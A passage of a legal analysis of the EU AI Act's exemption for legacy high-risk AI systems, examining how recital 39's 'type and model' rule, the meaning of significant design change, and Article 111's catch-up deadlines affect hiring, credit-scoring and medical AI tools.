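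## Placing on the market: a single copy or a whole model

A single sale before the cut-off can exempt every later sale of the same AI system, because recital 39 of the 2026 amendment applies the exemption to whole models instead of individual copies. The exemption covers copies sold to future customers as well as those already in use, so it is wider than Soares described in April 2026.

### The definitions

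Under Article 3 of the AI Act, making an AI system available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use.

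A software company that supplies a hiring tool to a distributor in Vienna has placed it on the market, even if no employer has used it yet. The distributor makes the tool available again by passing it on, but placing on the market happens only once. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruiters puts it into service when they start using it, without ever placing it on the market. Under Article 111(2), either event is enough if it happens before the cut-off.

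The definitions do not settle whether "an AI system" means one customer's copy or the product as a whole. If it means a copy, each licence sold after the cut-off covers a new system that is subject to the high-risk rules. If it means the product, the date of the first licence determines whether the rules apply to all later copies.

### The usual rule in product law

Under EU product law, each item is normally placed on the market separately. The European Commission's handbook on this law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), applies the concept of placing on the market to "each individual product, not to a type of product". The guide is not legally binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, calls it key to interpreting the rules. The Commission's *What does it mean placing a product on the Union market* explains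 that each item must therefore meet the requirements that apply on the date it is placed on the market.

Under this rule, a manufacturer whose doll fails stricter new toy rules must redesign it or stop selling it, even though earlier dolls of the same design stay legal. The number of exempt dolls therefore falls as they wear out, without any deadline.

Lawyers and developers have disagreed about how to apply this rule to software. In a discussion published by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, one view was that the first download of a program places it on the market and later downloads only make it available again. A participant objected that, under the Blue Guide, each individual product counts separately. OSADL (2026), an association for open-source software in industry, noted the same disagreement and advised companies to follow the strictest interpretation.

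That dispute was about the Cyber Resilience Act, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as the EU's general cybersecurity law for products with digital elements. The Commission took a position in guidance published on 27 July 2026. According to Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance* (2026), a technology company's summary, each unit of hardware is still placed on the market separately. For software, the provider places every copy of a version on the market when it first offers the finished version in the EU.

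### Recital 39 and "type and model"

Recital 39 applies a similar rule to all high-risk AI systems, including those in hardware. If at least one unit has been "lawfully placed on the market or put into service" in time, the exemption covers other units of the same "type and model". Companies may keep selling those units without additional obligations or certification as long as the design remains unchanged.

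*EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025), by two lawyers at Cooley, calls this a "significant divergence" from the treatment of physical products such as electronics. It discusses the Commission's proposal, but the adopted recital contains the same rule.

They are right about physical products. Suppose a company sells its first AI-based surgical robot in July 2028, just before the high-risk rules start for medical devices. Under the usual rule, a robot of the same model sold in 2031 would have to meet those rules, but under recital 39 it would not. The difference is smaller for downloadable software, because the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also treats identical copies as one product.

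A reasonable argument for counting models is that assessing every copy would be pointless, because a conformity assessment mainly examines a system's design and documentation, and a second copy of a program has the same flaws as the first. But the usual item-by-item rule would not require this. The provider would assess the model once and could then sell as many copies as it liked. The rule mainly stops companies from selling outdated models indefinitely, and recital 39 removes that limit.

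The best justification for the exemption is continuity of use, but the recital also covers buyers who have never used the system. A bank that first buys an old system in 2032, for example, does not yet depend on it and could choose a product that meets the Act's requirements.

The rule seems to have attracted little attention during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper from March, collects comments from 21 member states on a draft with an almost identical recital. None of them commented on that recital, although Poland objected to the one just before it, which gave providers more time to label AI-generated content.

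Soares wrote only of systems that companies had placed on the market or deployed before the new dates, which suggests a fixed group of old systems that will shrink as customers replace them. But under recital 39, that group can grow for years after the rules start. This strengthens the critics' conclusion about the market, because the old systems can compete with newer products for new customers.

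### How much weight the recital carries

Article 111(2) itself does not mention type and model. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent reference page, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts read the articles in light of them. In general, a recital can help to interpret an ambiguous article but cannot override a clear one.

A provider would argue that the article is ambiguous because "AI systems" can mean individual copies or whole models. The exemption ends when systems undergo significant changes "in their designs", and a design normally belongs to a whole model. Lawmakers also adopted the recital and the new wording of Article 111(2) in the same regulation, so the recital is direct evidence of what they meant.

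The opposing argument is that "placing on the market" had an established meaning in product law before the AI Act adopted the term. Lawmakers rewrote Article 111(2) in 2026 and could have added "type and model" to it. Courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and this one removes protections for health and fundamental rights.

The provider has the better case, especially for software. The item-by-item rule comes from a non-binding guide, and the Commission has already taken a different approach to software under the Cyber Resilience Act. To fine the provider, an authority would also have to explain why the provider should not have relied on an official text that expressly allowed the sale. The provider's case is weaker for hardware, where the item-by-item rule is well established.

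### A credit-scoring tool sold to forty-one banks

Suppose a company licenses a new credit-scoring tool to one bank on 30 November 2027. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) lists credit scoring among the Annex III uses, so the company has licensed the tool two days before the cut-off. By 2032 it has licensed the tool, unchanged, to forty more banks.

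| How to count | First bank | Forty later banks |
|---|---|---|
| By type and model (recital 39) | Exempt | Exempt |
| By individual item (Blue Guide) | Exempt | Rules apply |
| By software version (approach of the Cyber Resilience Act guidance) | Exempt | Exempt |

Under recital 39, the company never has to put the tool through a conformity assessment under the Act, although it made forty of its forty-one sales after the rules started. The later banks are exempt as deployers, so a bank that buys the tool in 2032 can use it without first assessing its effect on fundamental rights, but would have to do that assessment for a newer tool.

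A competitor that launches a similar tool on 3 December 2027 has to complete the conformity assessment before its first sale. The two companies could compete for the same banks for years under different rules, even if their products are equally risky.

The example assumes that the tool stays unchanged for more than four years. That is a strong assumption for credit scoring, because providers often retrain their models as borrowers and economic conditions change. Some of these updates would end the exemption.

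### Hard cases

The recital, but not the article, requires the first sale to be lawful. A medical device sold in July 2028 without the certificate that medical device law requires should not secure the exemption for later units. The outcome is less clear if a provider trained a credit-scoring tool on personal data it had collected illegally. The provider could argue that the training broke the law but the sale did not. The recital does not specify which laws matter.

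#### Software offered only online

Many companies run their software on their own servers and let customers use it through a browser, without giving them a copy. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance does not cover this case, because software that users only access remotely is outside that law, as Star notes. But the AI Act's definition requires only that the provider supply a system for use, and online access fits that description.

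Recital 39 may not be necessary in this case. If all customers use the same installation, there is only one system, and the provider placed it on the market when it first gave access to a customer in the EU. A customer who signs up in 2030 is then using a system that was already on the market.

The timing is harder to determine if the service is online before the cut-off but has no customers yet. Under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance, the first offer of finished software would count as placing it on the market, but the AI Act refers to "supply". A working service that EU customers can sign up for and use immediately has a good claim to the exemption, while a page that announces a future product does not. A provider that wants to be safe needs at least one customer before the cut-off.

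#### A free pilot

The lack of payment does not matter, because the definition of "making available" expressly includes supply free of charge. A pilot for a potential customer is also normally part of a commercial activity. If a bank uses the tool in November 2027 to help decide real loan applications, the provider has probably placed it on the market and put it into service.

The answer is different if the bank only runs an unfinished prototype on old applications to see how it performs. The bank is then evaluating the tool, not using it for its intended purpose, and the provider has not yet supplied a finished product. Even a genuine pilot protects later sales only if the provider sells the same type and model.

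#### A system built for in-house use

A bank that develops its own credit-scoring system and starts using it before the cut-off has put it into service in time. Only developing or testing it by then is not enough. The bank may have to prove from its own records when it started using the system, since there is no sales contract.

Suppose the bank then decides in 2029 to sell the system to other banks. Recital 39 is inconsistent on whether the exemption would cover those sales. One sentence applies the exemption where the type and model "has already been placed on the market", which the bank has not done. But under the next sentence, it is enough that one unit was placed on the market or put into service, and companies may then place other units of the same model on the market.

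The second sentence is more specific and matches the article, which also mentions both events, so the sale is probably exempt. That is hard to justify, because a system that only one bank had used could be sold across the whole market without a conformity assessment. A court that wanted to avoid this result could point out that the recital lets units "continue" to be placed on the market, which implies sales had already begun.

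#### Versions configured for each customer

Companies rarely sell complex software in the same form to every customer. One bank may want different risk thresholds, and another may want the tool to use its own customer data. Recital 39 does not define "type and model", so it is unclear how much two versions can differ and still count as the same type and model.

According to Star, the Cyber Resilience Act guidance treats versions that differ in components, configuration or enabled features as separate products. For example, the basic and professional editions of a program are separate products, and so are its Windows and Linux builds. If authorities applied this strict test to the AI Act, many of the forty later banks might have a new product that missed the cut-off.

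That would probably be too strict for ordinary settings. If the tool sold in November 2027 already let each bank choose the threshold for rejecting applicants, a bank that picks a different number is still using the same design. A version retrained on another bank's data is harder to defend as the same model, because it may give the same applicant a different score for different reasons. A version with a new module that analyses applicants' spending would be even harder to defend as the same model.

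This uncertainty could considerably limit the exemption for software that providers adapt to each customer, but it matters much less for standard products and for online services that give all customers the same version.

#### Real-world testing before launch

The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems on real people before launch, subject to safeguards such as a testing plan and, in most cases, informed consent. Under Article 3, a test that meets the Act's conditions does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A provider that tests a hiring tool this way in autumn 2027 but launches it in January 2028 has therefore missed the cut-off.

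The original rules on testing outside regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) covered only Annex III systems. The 2026 amendment extends them to Annex I products such as medical devices, and lets member states allow tests in sectors governed mainly by their own laws, such as aviation.

This puts careful providers at a disadvantage, because a company that launches its hiring tool before the cut-off gets the exemption, while a competitor that spends the same months on a supervised test does not.

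#### A launch outside the EU

Sales outside the EU do not count, because the definitions refer to the EU market or to use in the EU, and recital 39 refers to the first unit "on the Union market". A hiring tool sold in the United States since 2024 has to meet the high-risk rules if it gets its first EU customer in January 2028. One sale in Malta before the cut-off covers later sales in Germany, because the EU is a single market for this purpose.

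The exemption is harder to apply when a system stays abroad but its output is used in the EU. An American company might score loan applicants for a European bank on its own computers and send back only the scores. The Act can cover the company because the scores are used in the EU. But if the company never supplied the system itself to anyone in the EU, it may not have placed the system on the market or put it into service there. Read literally, Article 111(2) would then give the company no exemption, even if it had been providing the scores since 2025. The company could reply that providing scores is a way of supplying the system for use, but that argument is weaker than it would be for a tool that the bank's staff operate online.

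## Significant change: what ends the exemption

The critics' fourth premise assumes, in part, that legacy systems will stay unchanged. That depends partly on how much a provider can alter a system before the change counts as significant and ends the exemption. Neither the Act nor the 2026 amendment defines "significant". A complete redesign would end the exemption and a security fix almost certainly would not, but it is unclear whether several of the most common updates to AI software would. The exemption will probably be short for tools that depend on another company's language model, but it could last many years for software with its own fixed model.

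### Design, purpose and "unchanged"

Under Article 111(2), systems lose the exemption if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off. Recital 177 of the original Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to changes in "design or intended purpose". Recital 39 of the amendment allows further sales of a model as long as its design "remains unchanged", but requires full compliance only after "any significant change to the design".

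Taken literally, "remains unchanged" would mean that a provider could not sell its hiring tool to new customers under the exemption after even a tiny design change. This would discourage providers from fixing security flaws. Customers who already had the tool would stay exempt, because under the article only a significant change ends the exemption. It makes more sense to read "unchanged" as "not significantly changed", which fits both the article and the end of the recital.

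The missing reference to purpose is harder to resolve. A provider could take a tool marketed for ranking job applicants and start marketing it for choosing which employees to dismiss, without changing the code. The article mentions only design, and a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks.

The provider would probably lose the exemption anyway. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new AI system, and that a new purpose can be a substantial modification. A system that counts as new in 2029 was not on the market before the cut-off. The provider could reply that this rule is part of the Act from which its system is exempt, but an authority has to decide what counts as the same system before it can apply the exemption.

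### The missing conformity assessment

Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

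This works well for newer systems. The provider of a hiring tool launched in 2028 can plan for yearly retraining in its conformity assessment and set limits on how far accuracy may shift. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment.

But a legacy hiring tool never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is nothing to compare a change with. An AI-based medical device was assessed under medical device law, but that assessment did not cover all of the AI Act's requirements. There are at least four ways to deal with this gap.

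| Reading | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Without an assessment, every change is unforeseen | After any change that affects a matter covered by the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose |
| Without an assessment, the definition cannot apply | Never |
| The design at the cut-off replaces the assessment | After a change that goes beyond that design and creates new or greater risks, or alters the purpose |
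| Article 111(2) has its own test | After a major change to the original design, whatever its effect on compliance |

The exemption cannot survive every change, because Article 111(2) would then impose no condition. Treating every change as unforeseen is closer to the definition, but it would end the exemption after many ordinary updates and give the word "significant" little effect.

SRD Rechtsanwälte argue that the test for legacy systems depends on the original design and differs from the Act's other concepts of change. Their examples of changes that could end the exemption include adjustments to the operating software, changes to the system's architecture and fundamental technical redesigns. The article's wording supports this reading, but recital 177 expressly links "significant change" to "substantial modification".

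The most convincing solution is to use the design at the cut-off as the baseline. The recital requires equivalence only "in substance", so a court can keep the aim of the definition without requiring a document that does not exist. The Commission's Blue Guide on product law offers a similar test. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if it calls for new safeguards and the product either has become riskier, poses a different kind of danger or no longer matches the risks its maker first assessed.

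This solution has a weakness. In November 2027 a provider could write a plan that "foresees" every update it might want to make over the next ten years, and nobody would have checked the plan against the Act. A court should therefore give weight to functions the provider had built and tested by the cut-off, and little weight to functions it had only planned.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. In June 2026 Schnurr described them as still in development. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, also lists guidance on updates and modifications to existing systems.

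The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, repeat the rule in Article 111(2) without explaining what a significant change is. They also give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, a date the amendment has since replaced.

In late July, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) still described the classification guidelines as a draft. It expected separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain in the second or third quarter of the year. Final guidelines would help companies and authorities but would not bind the courts.

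### The precedent for older medical devices

The EU has already defined significant change for older medical devices. When the Medical Device Regulation replaced earlier directives, manufacturers could keep selling devices certified under the old rules for a transition period, as long as they did not significantly change the design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member states' experts, explains this condition.

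Schnurr suggests this guidance as a model for the AI Act because it combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. It is especially relevant to legacy systems because it also covers when an older product loses its transitional protection.

Under MDCG 2020-3, bug fixes and security updates are normally not significant changes. Adding a diagnostic function is significant, and so is automating a step that required the user's input. Extending a device's intended purpose ends its protection, but narrowing that purpose does not. If authorities took the same approach to AI, many improvements to a legacy system would end its exemption.

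The comparison is imperfect because those devices had been certified under the earlier directives. Their manufacturers could compare a new version with an approved one, but the provider of a legacy hiring tool has no approved version to use. The guidance is also less helpful for retraining, where the code may stay the same while the model's learned parameters change.

### Eight changes to a hiring tool

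The table uses the system's design at the cut-off date as the baseline for comparing changes. The hypothetical system is a CV-ranking tool that a company launches for private employers in November 2027 and changes in 2029.

| Change | Likely result | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Stays exempt | Clear |
| New threshold set through an existing menu | Stays exempt | Fairly clear |
| Retraining on newer data of the same kind | Probably stays exempt | Disputed |
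| Continuous learning built in before the cut-off | Probably stays exempt within its original limits | Disputed |
| Ranking CVs in an added language | Depends on what the tool could already do | Disputed |
| Minor update of the underlying language model | Depends on how much the results change | Disputed |
| Replacement of the underlying language model | Probably loses the exemption | Fairly clear |
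| Rejecting candidates instead of ranking them | Probably loses the exemption | Disputed if the software stays the same |

A security patch is the easiest case. Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act, and Schnurr notes that a criterion in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether an update introduces new or greater risks. A patch that only closes a security hole reduces risk. The update could count as a significant change if it also added a new scoring method.

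Changing a threshold usually doesn't end the exemption if the tool already let employers choose one. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that uses the vendor's own interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. He points out that this can alter the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. But the ability to make such adjustments was part of the original design. A threshold the provider fixed in the code is a harder case, because changing it alters the design.

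#### Retraining and continuous learning

Schnurr also describes an HR department that regularly retrains its model on the latest twelve months of applications. The provider of a legacy tool could argue that the design stays the same because the type of data and the training method do not change. But retraining can make the tool less accurate for groups such as women or older applicants, a risk the high-risk requirements are meant to address. The tool should keep its exemption after routine retraining if tests show similar results before and after, but lose it if its treatment of one group changes greatly, even if the provider did not intend the change.

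Adding a new kind of data is more likely to end the exemption. If the provider adds video interviews to a tool that previously processed only CVs, the tool evaluates people on different grounds and may make different mistakes.

Some systems keep learning from user feedback after launch. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A legacy provider cannot literally meet this condition, but it can still argue that learning does not change the design of a system built to learn. That argument is convincing only if the provider set and recorded limits on the learning before the cut-off, because otherwise almost any later behaviour could count as part of the original design.

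#### A new language model

Many hiring tools send CVs to a language model developed by another company. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces this model with a newer version, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. If the system has undergone a conformity assessment, he leaves open how the law treats the replacement, because the provider may have planned for it. A legacy provider has no such assessment to rely on. The language model is also a core component that can determine which candidates rank highest, so replacing it will usually be a significant change.

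The provider might reply that its own design consists of the instructions, the interface and the scoring rules, and that the model is an interchangeable part. This argument is plausible for a minor update that barely changes the rankings, but not for a new model that ranks many applicants differently.

Under Article 111(2), a system loses its exemption if it undergoes significant changes, regardless of who makes them. The hiring tool could therefore lose its exemption if the model's developer replaces the model without the hiring company's involvement.

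#### Languages and automatic rejection

Translating a recruitment tool's menus into Polish does not change how it assesses anyone. But if the tool starts ranking CVs written in Polish, it affects people on whom the provider may never have tested it. The exemption should survive if the tool could already read Polish CVs reliably and the provider is only starting to offer it in Poland, but probably not if the provider has to retrain the model first. Schnurr discusses a similar problem, in which an employer extends a tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, and considers it unclear when such an expansion within one high-risk use becomes substantial.

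If the provider of a system that ranks applicants adds a function that automatically rejects the bottom half, the change removes a human decision and alters both the system's design and its level of risk. The medical device guidance supports treating this as significant, since it considers a change significant when software replaces a user's input.

An employer could achieve a similar result without new software by never opening the applications at the bottom of the list. That would not change the system's design, and it would not necessarily change its intended purpose, because the draft guidelines follow the Act in defining purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The exemption could therefore still apply after a change in practice that matters greatly to applicants.

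#### Small changes that add up

A provider could also make many small updates, none of them significant alone. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates has together become a substantial modification, although he warns that this would add to companies' costs. For legacy systems, the text of Article 111(2) supports a good argument for adding the changes together. It refers to changes "as from that date", so the natural comparison is between the current design and the design at the cut-off, rather than between successive versions.

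An update to one AI system can also affect how well a different one works. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to warn staff when patients deteriorate after surgery. An update to the risk estimates makes the warning system less reliable. If the warning system were a legacy system, it would probably stay exempt, because its own design has not changed.

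### When the customer makes the change

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 of the Act. Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

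If the retailer did this to a legacy tool after the cut-off, it would have to put the modified version through a conformity assessment and take on a provider's other duties. The vendor's other customers should keep their exemption, since their copies have not changed. The vendor might not find out about the modification, because according to Schnurr the Act does not directly require a customer to notify the original provider.

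The retailer would need information about the original training data and tests. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, and the 2026 amendment allows fines for breaching this duty. It is unclear whether the duty applies to the vendor of a legacy system. The vendor could argue that it is exempt from the whole Act because it has not changed the system. The retailer would then be responsible for a system it may not be able to document.

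A company can also create a high-risk system from a general-purpose one. Paul, Weiss warns that a business may become a provider if it configures or fine-tunes a general-purpose model for an Annex III use. If a company turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool in 2029, the chatbot's launch in 2026 should not exempt the new tool.

The draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A chatbot marketed that way before the cut-off could therefore be a legacy system. An employer that first used the unmodified chatbot to rank job applicants in 2029 could argue that neither the chatbot's design nor its intended purpose had changed.

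### Who has to prove that a design is unchanged

Article 111(2) does not assign the burden of proof. A company that relies on an exemption normally has to show that it qualifies, so a provider should be ready to prove that its system was on the market before the cut-off. But the Act applies to an existing system "only if" its design changes significantly, which suggests that an authority seeking to fine the provider has to prove the change.

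The authority may struggle to do so, because the provider has most of the evidence and, if exempt, does not have to keep the technical documentation that the Act requires for newer systems. For some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to the system, explain how it works and retain documents. A company's objection that these powers do not apply to an exempt system would be weak, because nobody could otherwise check whether the exemption still applied.

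SRD Rechtsanwälte advise companies to document the system's design before the cut-off, including the types of data, training methods, decision thresholds and business purposes, and to keep anonymised sample inputs. The provider of a CV-ranking tool could then run the same sample CVs through it in 2031 and compare the rankings with those from 2027. Very different rankings would be hard to explain if the design had not changed, though similar rankings would not prove that it was unchanged.

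This advice is not legally binding. The provider will usually be the first to decide whether its own update is significant, and it has a financial interest in deciding that the update is not.

### How long a design lasts

Schnurr argues that routine updates should not trigger a new assessment because frequent updates are an intrinsic part of building and maintaining AI systems. CERRE's project received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from a lenient rule. His description of the industry is still plausible, but he does not measure how often high-risk systems change or how many of those changes would be significant.

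Developers of language models publish retirement dates, which provide more specific evidence. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and shut it down in January 2024. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and retired it in July 2025. OpenAI removed the GPT-4.5 preview from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Any product that depended on one of these models had to switch to another model or stop working in its existing form.

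If replacing the model is a significant change, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could lose its exemption by 2029 or 2030, even if its provider would have preferred not to change the tool. The critics' word "permanently" therefore poorly describes the exemption for tools that rely on a model hosted by another company.

A bank can run a fixed credit-scoring model on its own servers for as long as the model remains useful, and a software company can do the same with a language model it has downloaded, because no outside supplier can force either of them to change. They may also postpone improvements to keep the exemption.

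Caroli's claim about hiring software already allows for this, because it covers only tools that nobody substantially alters. Vranken's forecast for a large share of systems needs evidence that many systems will keep their designs until their owners retire them. The short lives of hosted language models are evidence against the forecast, at least for tools that depend on them.

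## Catch-up deadlines: who has one and who has none

Some existing AI systems must comply with the Act by a fixed date even if their design never changes. Article 111 sets four of these catch-up deadlines, but none covers high-risk systems intended only for private customers. A private bank's credit-scoring tool can therefore stay exempt until its design changes significantly, as the critics claim in their third premise. That premise is less certain for products sold to both private and public customers, because the public-sector deadline may apply to the whole product.

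### The four deadlines

The table lists the deadlines in the amended article, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it.

| Existing system | Launched before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| Generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 (duty to mark their output) |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Start of the high-risk rules | 2 August 2030 |
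| AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| All other high-risk systems | Start of the high-risk rules | No deadline |

The large-scale IT systems are databases that the member states share for border control, visas, asylum and policing. One of them, Eurodac, stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers.

The date Soares gave for public authorities, 31 December 2030, is the deadline for the shared databases. She may have confused the two dates because recital 177 gives both in a single sentence. The deadline for public authorities was already 2 August 2030 in the 2024 text, and none of the Commission, Parliament or the Council proposed moving it in 2026.

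The first two deadlines in the table mostly affect private companies, so lawmakers had no general objection to making companies update existing products. The 2026 amendment itself set the deadline for synthetic content, which gave the makers of existing image generators four months to start marking their output. The same amendment gave the makers of existing hiring tools an exemption with no end date.

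Marking is a narrower task than meeting the high-risk requirements, which may involve reconstructing how a provider trained and tested a system years earlier. That could justify a longer transition for high-risk systems, but providers that sell them to public authorities must meet the same requirements by August 2030.

The developer of an older language model must meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including documentation, by August 2027. This deadline does not cover high-risk systems built on the model, so a company that used it to build a CV-ranking tool before the cut-off still does not have to put the tool through a conformity assessment.

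For public authorities, the delay shortens the transition. A system launched in July 2026 has about four years to comply, but one launched at the end of November 2027 has two years and eight months. Both are exempt for now but must eventually comply.

The amendment did not move the 2 August 2027 cut-off for the shared databases. A high-risk component launched in October 2027 would be too late for the database rule but early enough for the general exemption. It would probably have to comply by August 2030, five months before the deadline for a component launched in July 2027.

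### Why public authorities have a deadline

Recital 177 gives "public accountability" as the reason for this deadline but does not elaborate. The reasoning is probably that people cannot choose which authority decides their case. An asylum seeker, for example, cannot try another immigration office the way a rejected borrower can try another bank.

This is a good reason to be stricter with public authorities, but it does not explain why private companies should have no deadline. Lawmakers put hiring and credit scoring on the high-risk list because private decisions can also do serious harm. Going to another bank helps little if several banks use the same scoring tool.

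The public-sector deadline also weakens the argument that older systems should be exempt so that their use isn't interrupted. If the company behind a benefits agency's software has gone out of business, the agency may have to replace the software or switch it off by August 2030. Lawmakers accepted that risk for public services, where an interruption could do more harm than at a private employer.

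Public-sector operators must "take the necessary steps to comply" by 2 August 2030, which probably means that they must actually comply by then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a chart by a privacy think tank, treats the date as a deadline for actual compliance, and a deadline for making an effort would have little purpose. A provider might still argue that a serious effort is enough, because the database components must "be brought into compliance", which is stricter wording.

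The sentence also does not expressly limit the deadline to older systems. A company that first sells a system to a ministry in 2029 might therefore claim that it has until August 2030 to comply. This argument is weak because the article's title refers to systems already on the market and the sentence qualifies the exemption for those systems.

### Three hard cases at the boundary

The public-sector deadline covers high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities". The Act does not define "public authority". A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's own documents, so how the provider describes its customers can decide whether the system has a deadline.

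#### One product for public and private hospitals

Suppose a company launches software in November 2027 that decides which emergency patients need treatment first, and sells it to public and private hospitals.

Some public hospitals may not be public authorities. Article 27, on fundamental rights assessments, uses the broader categories of "bodies governed by public law" and private entities providing public services, but Article 111(2) uses neither. A hospital run directly by a city government probably counts as a public authority, but it is less clear whether a hospital the city owns through a separate company does.

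If at least some of the public hospitals count as public authorities, the software is intended for public authorities as well as other users. The deadline applies to "providers and deployers" of such a system, so on a literal reading it also binds a private hospital that uses the same software. Recital 39 of the amendment gives this reading some support, because it treats all units of a model alike for the exemption. A provider that relies on that treatment to gain the exemption could not consistently argue that the deadline depends on who the individual customer is.

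The provider could object that public accountability doesn't justify imposing duties on a private hospital. This is a fair objection to the hospital's duties as a deployer, but a weaker one to the provider's own duties. The provider has to put the software through a conformity assessment anyway to keep its public customers after August 2030, and it could then supply the compliant version to everyone. It might instead keep an unchanged edition for private hospitals, but that would probably work only if the edition were genuinely separate and its sales materials limited it to private customers.

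The same problem affects the critics' main example, the hiring tool, because city governments also hire people. If a provider advertises its CV-ranking tool to public employers as well as companies, the tool arguably has to comply by August 2030. Caroli's claim that a hiring tool could stay outside the Act indefinitely therefore holds most clearly for tools intended only for private employers.

#### A private contractor working for a public agency

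A benefits agency might pay a company to assess applications with the company's own AI system. The company could argue that the system is intended for its own use, not for use by a public authority.

Annex III covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits if they are used by public authorities "or on behalf of public authorities". Article 111(2) leaves out the phrase "on behalf of", which suggests that it may not cover contractors.

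However, the purpose of the deadline suggests that it should still apply when an agency outsources the work. The agency remains accountable for its decisions and should not be able to escape the deadline by hiring a contractor. The Act also defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority". If the agency sets the criteria and controls how the contractor uses the system, the agency may be the deployer, and the deadline should apply. The contractor has a better case that the deadline does not apply if it runs a general scoring service for many private clients and the agency is just another customer.

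#### A general tool later bought by a ministry

Suppose a provider launches a hiring tool for private companies in November 2027, and a ministry buys it in 2029. At launch, the tool was not intended for public authorities and had no catch-up deadline.

If the provider sells the tool directly to the ministry, its offer and instructions show that it now intends the tool for a public authority, so the tool should have to comply by August 2030. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the deadline by leaving public customers out of its first brochure. If the ministry buys the tool in 2031, the deadline will have passed, so the provider should have to bring the tool into compliance before the sale.

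The answer is less clear if the ministry buys the tool from a reseller and the provider's materials exclude public-sector use. The provider did not intend that use, so the deadline, read literally, may not apply. A court could still hold the ministry to its duties as a deployer, but it would have to rely more on the deadline's purpose than on its wording.

### End dates for older medical devices

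The EU's Medical Device Regulation shows that lawmakers can combine a test for significant changes with an end date. Its transition period for older devices began in 2021 and was originally due to end in May 2024.

A 2023 amendment extended the transition period for medical devices because too few assessment bodies were available and the EU feared device shortages. The period now ends on 31 December 2027 for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and on 31 December 2028 for most others. To qualify for the extension, manufacturers generally had to apply for certification under the new rules by May 2024.

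After these dates, a manufacturer cannot supply the old model to new customers, but a hospital can keep using a device it already bought. During the transition, the new rules on registration, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents also apply to older devices. The AI Act sets no such duties for legacy AI systems.

The comparison supports the critics on this point, because most legacy hiring and credit-scoring tools have never passed an assessment like the one these devices passed to get their old certificates, yet the tools' exemption has no end date.

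It also shows that end dates can slip. An end date for AI in regulated products could be delayed by the same shortage of assessment bodies. A delay is less likely for hiring and credit-scoring tools, which do not need an outside assessment.

### Ways to close the gap

Lawmakers had several ways to narrow the exemption and could still use some of them. The table shows how each would affect two hiring tools intended only for private employers, assuming neither tool's design changes significantly.

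| Option | Launched in May 2026 | Launched in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Exempt, no end date | Exempt, no end date |
| End date for all legacy systems | Must comply by the end date | Must comply by the end date |
| Cut-off kept at August 2026 | Exempt, no end date | Must comply from December 2027 |
| Registration only | Provider must register the tool | Provider must register the tool |
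| Review clause | Exempt unless lawmakers amend the Act | Exempt unless lawmakers amend the Act |

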